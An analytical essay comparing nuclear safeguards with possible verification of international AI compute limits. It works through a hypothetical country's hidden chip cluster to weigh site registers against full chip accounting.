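Until 1992, the IAEA officially knew of only one small Soviet-supplied reactor and a test assembly in North Korea, which the country had placed under safeguards in 1977. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes the country's first declaration under its comprehensive agreement, which took effect nearly five years late. The declaration added another reactor, a fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. One of the larger reactors could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, or five to six significant quantities. The IAEA learned far more in one month from the wider duty to declare than it had from 15 years of inspecting listed items.

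The declaration was still incomplete. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA sampled the plutonium and the waste. According to its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples did not match each other or the history North Korea had given for the fuel. Fischer adds that the analyses pointed to several separate operations. There had to be more plutonium, but nobody could say whether it was grams or kilograms.

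The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that looked like nuclear waste stores and that North Korea had tried to disguise with trees. Samples from inside might have shown how much plutonium was missing. North Korea said the sites were military and refused to let inspectors examine them. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, the nuclear equivalent of a challenge inspection. North Korea refused and gave notice in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement.

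Inspectors had found the discrepancy and two places that might explain it, but couldn't resolve it. Thirty years after the declaration, the IAEA (2022) reported that it had been unable to verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete. According to another passage from that year's reporting, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, inspectors had had no access to any site in the country since April 2009.

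Chips leave no physical evidence comparable to nuclear waste. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so inspectors can use a sample to detect a false history years later. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has only served customers, so inspectors have to rely on logs, meter readings and saved copies of the model.

### The Additional Protocol

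After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA began to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. Its existing agreements allowed unannounced visits and environmental sampling at declared sites, where tiny particles can reveal unreported work. Going further required new legal powers, which the IAEA set out in 1997 in the Additional Protocol, a supplement that each country signs separately. Signatories report on their nuclear plans, manufacturing and trade, and inspectors can visit related places outside the declared facilities.

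What the IAEA can conclude about a country still depends on their agreement. In its findings for 2024, reprinted by Energy Jobline (2025), the IAEA vouched only for the listed items in India, Israel and Pakistan, which still have item-specific agreements. For 31 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it vouched only for the material they had declared. The IAEA considers a protocol in force necessary for the wider conclusion that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

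Inspecting nuclear material takes a large organisation. In 2024, IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The IAEA has concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but still can't determine whether material from that programme remains outside inspection.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure of inspections under the protocol, whereas the older system had repeatedly missed undeclared sites. This record is encouraging, but only a few governments are known to have attempted serious violations, and the record would not include a programme that was successfully hidden.

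Baker, who later led the RAND study of AI verification, also observes that every strong nuclear scheme grew out of a weaker one. Governments could do the same for AI by starting with an incomplete scheme and giving it powers they can quickly extend. The nuclear process took 36 years, from 1961 to 1997. This slow pace was workable because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changed little in that time.

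### A significant quantity of compute

To set a significant quantity for compute, an authority would have to decide which training run it wants to prevent and how quickly it expects to notice one. The time matters because training doesn't use chips up. Eight kilograms of plutonium are still 8 kilograms a year later, whereas a chip that runs for a year does twelve times as much computation as one that runs for a month. At 40% of rated speed, these are the numbers of H100s that could finish a run before the authority noticed:

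| Training run to prevent | Detection within one month | Within three months | Within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 950 | 320 | 79 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,500 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 95,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |

The largest number is 1,200 times the smallest, and nobody has shown which training run would be equivalent to one bomb. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such equivalent, because a single nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

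The right detection time is also uncertain. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time, the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one, at about a year. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks the breakout time for some dangerous changes to AI could be hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months. For example, a developer needs no new training run to secretly switch off a safety feature.

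### Why the quantity keeps falling

Any threshold the authority sets will soon be too high, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers call this saving a compute efficiency gain and multiply it by the number of operations performed to get effective compute. If a new method needs only a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25 of effective compute. Inspectors can try to measure the operations, but the model's capabilities depend on effective compute.

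Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three that are close together. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the annual fall was fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated threefold. This last estimate measures the compute needed to run models, not train them, so it supports the other two less than it appears to.

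MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the minimum training compute needed to match an earlier model's performance has fallen. For each level on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. A weighted average of these lines gives a 60-fold fall each year, though the weights are subjective. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post considers 60-fold too high and threefold too low, but finds the 16-fold to 26-fold falls at three of the levels reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, for the compute needed to reach a benchmark score.

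The faster rates may be the relevant ones for a hidden project, which could start by copying what others have already achieved. The table shows how many H100s, running for one month, could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Annual fall in compute needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 95,000 | 32,000 | 11,000 |
| 16-fold | 95,000 | 5,900 | 370 |
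| 60-fold | 95,000 | 1,600 | 26 |

If the compute needed for a given result kept falling at the fastest past rate, a project that needs one of the world's larger data centres today would fit into four eight-chip servers in two years. Past rates may not continue, especially if a treaty restricts research, but even the slowest would be disruptive. If the significant quantity of plutonium fell by two-thirds each year, it would drop from 8 kilograms to 0.9 in two years, and inspectors would need measurements nine times as precise.

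The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research that attributes most of the apparent progress to a few methods that help more at larger scales. In one illustration, a method doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. If that research is right, an authority that cut every threshold by the same factor each year would cut the ones for small runs too far. Baker suggests updating compute thresholds as algorithms improve, so a treaty would need a way to change them without renegotiating each time.

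### More chips, and smaller dangerous quantities

The world's stock of AI chips was about 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 and is growing, while the amount of compute needed to pose a danger is shrinking. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year.

Suppose an authority can account for the world's chips to within 1%, and the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year. At first the error is 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 1.6 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each month. A year later the error is 375,000. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model then takes only 32,000 chips for a month, so the unaccounted chips could support 12 such runs a month. After two years they could support 89. The authority would have to become 7.5 times as accurate every year to keep the number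 of possible hidden runs from rising.

Chips and fissile material also differ in other ways that affect how easily an authority can limit them:

| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Easier to bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian uses | Few, mostly fuel and research | Nearly every industry | Fissile material |
| Owners | Mostly states and licensed operators | Five companies hold most, many others hold the rest | Neither clearly |
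| Growth of the stock | Gradual | About 2.5-fold a year | Fissile material |
| Physical signature | Radiation, even in storage | Heat and power use, only when running | Fissile material |
| Remote use | Impossible | Routine | Fissile material |
| Divisibility | Useless as a bomb until brought together | Can work together from separate sites | Fissile material |
| Replacement | Lasts for decades or longer | Outdated within a few years | Chips |
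| Copying the product | Every weapon needs more material | A trained model can be copied almost for free | Fissile material |

Civilian use of AI chips makes undeclared stockpiles harder to interpret. An inspector who finds separated plutonium at an undeclared site has probably found a serious violation, but 10,000 undeclared AI chips might belong to a bank that forgot to register them. Strict limits on compute would also sacrifice more economic benefit than limits on nuclear material. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI is useful across the whole economy.

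Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an authority could learn about most chips from these five companies. The other 29% would be more than 4 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete about 46 training runs of 10^26 FLOP every month if their owners could combine them.

A customer in another country can misuse a cluster without moving any chips, so an inspector who finds every chip in its place has not ruled out misuse. In early reactor inspections, by contrast, inspectors who confirmed that the fuel was still at the site could conclude that nobody had diverted it. Reactors do have a milder version of the misuse problem, because an operator could use one to turn undeclared uranium into plutonium.

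Late detection is a much more serious problem for compute than for fissile material because trained models can be copied. In 1991 inspectors could remove the six grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly produced. If they seized a cluster after it had trained a forbidden model, they would have the chips, but copies of the model might already be elsewhere. Anyone with a copy would still need chips to run it, though usually far fewer than to train it.

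Chips go out of date quickly, which is an advantage. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and by January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). As newer chips arrive, a hidden stock of 20,000 H100s makes up a shrinking share of the world's compute, so a hidden project using them is less likely to overtake everyone else. But the danger that those chips will produce a model above a fixed level of ability grows as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same chips could do nine times as much effective work after two years.

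### The case for the nuclear analogy

Chips are easier to trace from their source than uranium. Uranium occurs naturally in many countries, and Iraq extracted some while making fertiliser, but AI chips have to be manufactured. Brundage considers the nuclear analogy better than many people think, and computing supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. There is one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC depends on, compared with nine nuclear-armed states. But nuclear-armed states are not suppliers, so uranium mines would be a fairer comparison. They also outnumber the two or three plants that make most AI chips.

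Chips are also separate objects that inspectors can count exactly, whereas measurement error can hide 80 kilograms of plutonium in a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms.

Governments have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Baker notes that nearly all countries agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. So a government worried about the safety of its data centres might still agree to list them. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less.

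AI Frontiers replies that the chip supply chain won't stay this concentrated. Smugglers already get around export controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. The essay describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. It recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models for governing AI.

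Smuggling is limited evidence that compute is harder to bound than fissile material. Hundreds of thousands of chips have probably reached China illegally, but inspectors also found European centrifuge technology in Iraq, and governments responded by strengthening nuclear inspections. China's own chip production is a more serious problem, unless a treaty opens its factories to inspectors.

Brundage says that tracking the ten largest data centres may be very feasible because each costs billions of dollars, but he expects the top 100 to be much harder to track, and the top 1,000 harder still. The largest sites will remain conspicuous, since Epoch AI finds that the record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But as algorithms improve, smaller sites will be able to train models that only the largest can train now.

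### Which nuclear methods carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three of them in detail.

A shared database of public information gets the highest feasibility rating. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI, including data on hardware shipments, without any government's permission. Epoch AI's list of data centres already does part of this. Krawec accepts that the database would be incomplete, and it would be least complete for sites their owners wanted to keep secret.

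Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Countries can send the IAEA trade data that their agreements don't require, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers could similarly publish summaries of the compute they use. This could make disclosure more normal before a treaty exists, but it can't reveal an owner who chooses not to report.

Itemised inventories get the lowest of the three ratings, although they suit chips very well. A nuclear facility has to list all its material by type, quantity, form and location, and a data centre could confidentially submit the same kind of list for its chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec objects that no international body has the power to demand these lists. If a treaty created such a body, an inventory of chips with serial numbers would be more exact than many plutonium accounts. The ratings therefore show how soon someone could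 start using a tool, not how much it would prove.

Carlson and colleagues describe two further checks that would work for chips. The first is transit matching, in which the IAEA compares the sender's report of a shipment with the receiver's. The second guards against borrowing, in which one facility uses another's material to hide a loss during an inspection. Chips are easy to move and look alike, so to detect borrowing, inspectors would have to compare serial numbers across sites or visit several sites on the same day.

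Inspectors can check for fissile material with radiation detectors, environmental samples and chemical analysis of waste. These methods have no direct counterpart for chips, though power sensors, network samples and recomputation may eventually provide comparable evidence.

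## Comparing the two scopes on one worked example

Nuclear inspectors learned from real failures what a list of facilities can miss. AI has no such record, because no government has tried both kinds of scheme on the same chips. A hypothetical country, here called Arland, allows a comparison on the same numbers. It has 10 million H100-equivalents:

| Where the chips are | H100-equivalents | Sites | Owners |
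|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 8,000,000 | 80 | 12 |
| Small sites | 1,900,000 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| One hidden cluster | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, a typical AI data centre has around 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the 8 million fill 80 large sites. The other site and owner counts are assumptions. Arland's stock is very large for a single country, at about half of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that *Largest AI Data Center* gives for worldwide sales through 2025.

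Arland has promised a treaty partner that nobody on its territory will carry out a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025. The hidden cluster has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of rated speed, the cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and would reach the limit in 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

### What inspectors find under each scheme

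The first scheme registers data centres with at least 20,000 H100-equivalents, a threshold close to the 25 megawatts in US Senate bill S.5054. Inspectors deal with 12 companies and visit each of the 80 large sites four times a year, for a total of 320 visits. They can confirm 8 million chips, but they don't know that the country has 10 million. Their files don't cover the 1.9 million chips that are legally exempt from registration or the 100,000 that are illegally unregistered.

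Under this scheme, someone has to find the hidden cluster by other means. If satellite images, informants and intelligence agencies together have a 30% chance of exposing it in any year, whichever scheme Arland adopts, they have a 13% chance of exposing it during the 145-day run and a 50% chance within 1.9 years.

The second scheme accounts for all chips. All 1,512 law-abiding owners declare their holdings every 90 days. Inspectors visit each large site once a year and one in five of the small ones, which makes 460 visits. They compare the declared total of 9.9 million with the number Arland should have according to sales, import and scrapping records. If those records are accurate to within 3%, the expected stock is 10 million ± 300,000, and unaccounted-for compute is 100,000 ± 300,000 chips. The error is three times the size of the hidden cluster. The same result could come from a country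 hiding 400,000 chips, or from an honest one whose records overstate its stock by 100,000.

Suppose inspectors treat 300,000 as a 95% range and raise an alarm only when the gap is larger. They would wrongly suspect an honest country 2.5% of the time and detect Arland's hidden cluster about 10% of the time. Waiting for the next account doesn't help much, because most of the error comes from old records and carries over. If each account takes 30 days to reconcile, any alarm comes within 120 days of the owner setting up the cluster, which leaves inspectors at least 25 days to find the building before the run ends.

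The third scheme combines the two and takes 700 visits. Its main benefit is that visits to the large sites can improve the account. Inspectors match the serial numbers of the 8 million chips there against factory lists, which leaves only 2 million chips in doubt. If the errors affected all chips equally, the remaining error would be 3% of 2 million, or 60,000, and the hidden cluster would trigger an alarm 90% of the time. However, the chips with the worst records are often resold, scrapped or smuggled ones, and few of these end up in the largest data centres. If all of the error came from the other 2 million chips, it would still be 300,000 and the chance of an alarm would still be 10%.

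| | Register of large sites | Chip account | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in declared places | 8 million | 9.9 million | 9.9 million |
| Chips missed | 1.9 million lawful, 100,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden |
| Owners who must declare | 12 | 1,512 | 1,512 |
| Inspection visits a year | 320 | 460 | 700 |
| Alarm from the records | Never | 10%, within 120 days | 10 to 90%, within 120 days |
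| Chance of any warning within 145 days | 13% | 22% | 22 to 92% |

The last row includes the outside search, which may matter more than the records. If the search had an 80% chance of success each year, the register's 13% would rise to 47% and the account's 22% to 52%. A single site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, so the 80% chance may be closer to the truth.

If the treaty partner could have only one scheme, the register would be the better choice on the original numbers. The account raises the chance of a warning by nine percentage points, but it brings in 1,500 more owners and leaves each large site with one visit a year instead of four. Those visits matter because a declared site with 100,000 chips could also complete the forbidden run in 145 days. It would have to drop all its other work to do so, which inspectors should notice if they come every quarter.

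### The same sum for a 2026 training run

The largest training runs are now about twice Arland's limit. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10^27 operations; OpenAI doesn't publish the figure. Reports about the hardware support this estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI trained the model on just over 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days. Each chip is rated at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform between 7.8 × 10^26 and 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP in that time.

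*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a higher estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and expects 2 × 10^28 by 2028. Here is what these numbers mean for a hidden cluster:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Chips needed to finish in 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arland's limit | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 100,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 290 days | 200,000 |
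| Higher estimate for 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 376 days | 260,000 |
| Forecast for 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 16 years | 4 million |

Replacing 5 × 10^26 with 10^27 doubles the time inspectors have. The outside search then has a 25% chance of exposing the cluster before the run ends. But a violator who wanted to finish sooner could use 200,000 chips, or even 260,000, and still be within the account's 3% error.

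These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* expects developers to train their largest models mainly with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed. The commenter calculates that 200,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 8-bit precision. At that precision, Arland's hidden cluster would complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 145 days and reach the treaty limit in 72.

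Only the training run forecast for 2028 changes the conclusion. Completing it in 145 days would take a hidden cluster of 4 million chips, or 40% of the country's stock, which would be hard to hide under any of the three schemes. An agreement that only tries to prevent secret frontier runs is therefore much easier to verify than one with a fixed limit that frontier runs passed long ago.

### Which changes reverse the ranking

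The register came out ahead of the account mainly because the account was too inaccurate to justify its cost. Other assumptions give a different answer:

| Change | Chance that the account raises an alarm | Better single scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Register |
| Records accurate to within 1% | 50% | Account |
| Records accurate to within 0.5% | 97.5% | Account |
| Register threshold lowered to 16 H100-equivalents | 10% | About equal |
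| Stock grows 2.6-fold, error stays at 3% | 4% | Register |
| Developers can split training across small sites | 10% | Account |

Better records reverse the ranking most decisively. As a rule of thumb, the account reliably reveals a hidden cluster if the cluster is at least twice as large as the account's error. That threshold is 600,000 chips when the error is 3%, and it falls to 100,000 when the error is 0.5%. Reaching 0.5% would be hard. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If Arland had bought them all, a 5% mistake in counting those shipments alone would have been as large as the hidden cluster.

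A lower threshold adds the 1,900 small sites to the register, but it doesn't expose the hidden cluster, whose owner was already breaking the law. It mainly makes the register as burdensome as the account. Since the authority would then have everyone's declarations, it might as well collect sales records too.

As computing capacity grows, the same percentage error in the account covers more chips. Epoch AI finds that world AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, Arland would have 26 million H100-equivalents next year, and a 3% error would amount to 780,000 of them. To keep detecting a cluster of 100,000 reliably, the authority would have to reduce the error to about 0.2%.

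The ranking also reverses if split training is workable, because the violator no longer has to hide a building. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, and assume that the split makes the run 30% more expensive. Each site would have 5,000 chips, far below the register's threshold, so its owner could lawfully leave it unregistered. The run would take 188 days with their 30% penalty, or about 260 using Epoch AI's rule of thumb for training on separate groups of chips. The account would still miss the chips 90% of the time, but omitting them would be an offence.

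The lawful small sites then matter too. If someone could combine all 1.9 million of their chips, the chips could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. A register limited to large sites would not show this capacity.

Split training also makes the declared sites harder to check. The forbidden run would take up 1.25% of the output of all 80 large data centres if it were spread evenly over them for 145 days. Inspectors who don't know whether the chips reached 35% or 45% of their rated speed are already uncertain about an eighth of that output. Neither scope solves this problem, because under both, inspectors learn where the chips are but not what they compute.

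### Chips, layers or managed access

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because small hidden sites are hard to find and fewer than 20 factories make the chips. They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. A rule for every data centre above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings. Most would contain no AI chips, some would contain a government's classified networks, and inspectors who got inside would still need to look for AI chips.

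In Arland, hidden sites are hard to find only when the violator splits the hardware among small sites. A single 130-megawatt site is far easier to find than 20 sites of 6 megawatts, and a chip account with a 3% error would probably miss both. The small number of factories helps inspectors count new chips but not those already sold. Scher and Thiergart partly anticipated this in 2024, when they urged governments to start tracking existing chips immediately, including resales of H100s. They also expect an international agreement to benefit from monitoring data centre construction as well as chips, so they rank the two methods rather than reject one.

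Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

In Arland, the technical layers would help most with the 8 million chips in large sites, where inspectors can install equipment. The hidden cluster's owner won't let anyone attach a sensor, so finding it depends mostly on people. If each of the three personnel layers had an independent 30% chance of exposing the cluster during the run, together they would have a 66% chance, and adding the account's 10% chance would raise that to 69%. Baker and colleagues warn that violators could probably get around the technical layers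 until research advances considerably. Many of Arland's small sites would also be below the scale they consider, unless the owners pooled their chips.

That research has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing frontier AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that checks declared work by repeating parts of it, using one rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing runs racks of H100s that a government-funded team tries to trick, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. Both projects are useful, but they operate on a far smaller scale than 80 data centres.

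Harack and colleagues think that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust to analyse confidential information. Arland would have to install the monitoring hardware at its 80 large sites. But if the country's compute stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 176 million H100-equivalents in three years, so the hardware would have to be in production well before the deadline.

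Friedman objects that a technical solution doesn't give rival governments a reason to accept it. He would rather start with managed access to declared civilian clusters (inspections with agreed limits), advance notifications, crisis hotlines and joint tests for particular dangerous abilities. Early obligations would be narrow and concessions reversible. He criticises Plan A for trying to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years when many of the necessary systems don't exist.

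Both approaches could miss Arland's hidden cluster. An account that covered 99% of Arland's 10 million chips could still leave out 100,000, enough to omit the entire cluster. Managed access would not find the cluster either, and would also leave out any military sites. Friedman's proposal is still the easiest to start, and it would give inspectors practice at the large sites. But it would be a poor basis for a cap on training, because a government could comply with every inspection and train the forbidden model elsewhere.

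### Choosing a scope for each purpose

A domestic regulator enforcing safety rules can begin with the register of large sites. In Arland, it would deal with only 12 companies to cover 80% of the chips. Scher and Thiergart agree that monitoring data centres may be enough when the regulated companies are not very adversarial. But the regulator shouldn't assume that the best-known developers use most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

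Enforcing export controls requires a chip account, but only of exported chips. If 4 million of Arland's H100-equivalents came from one foreign supplier, the exporting government could ignore the other 6 million, but a 3% error would still leave 120,000 in doubt. However, export officials can investigate a single false invoice without reconciling the whole account, so an incomplete account is more useful to them than to a treaty partner. A list of large data centres would help them confirm deliveries, but it would miss chips that a reseller diverted before they reached a large data centre.

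A mutual cap on training needs both scopes and some way to check what declared chips are doing. The accuracy of the account determines which cap the parties can verify. With a 3% error, inspectors can reliably rule out hidden clusters of 600,000 chips or more, and 600,000 chips could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 145 days. A cap at that level would be verifiable but would not restrain anyone today, since it is about three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Verifying a cap of 10^27 FLOP would require an error of at most 1%, and a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require at most 0.5%. If Arland's records aren't that accurate, its treaty partner has to search more effectively or accept more doubt.

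A full halt is the most demanding case. Arland's hidden cluster could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in seven hours, and 1,000 chips could reach it in 29 days. Those 1,000 chips are 0.01% of the country's stock, far too few to show up in any realistic account. A halt would therefore require Arland to move nearly all its chips into monitored sites and stop adding chips, so that the error in the account no longer grew with the stock. Most of the disruption would fall on the 1,500 small owners, whom a domestic regulator could largely have left alone.
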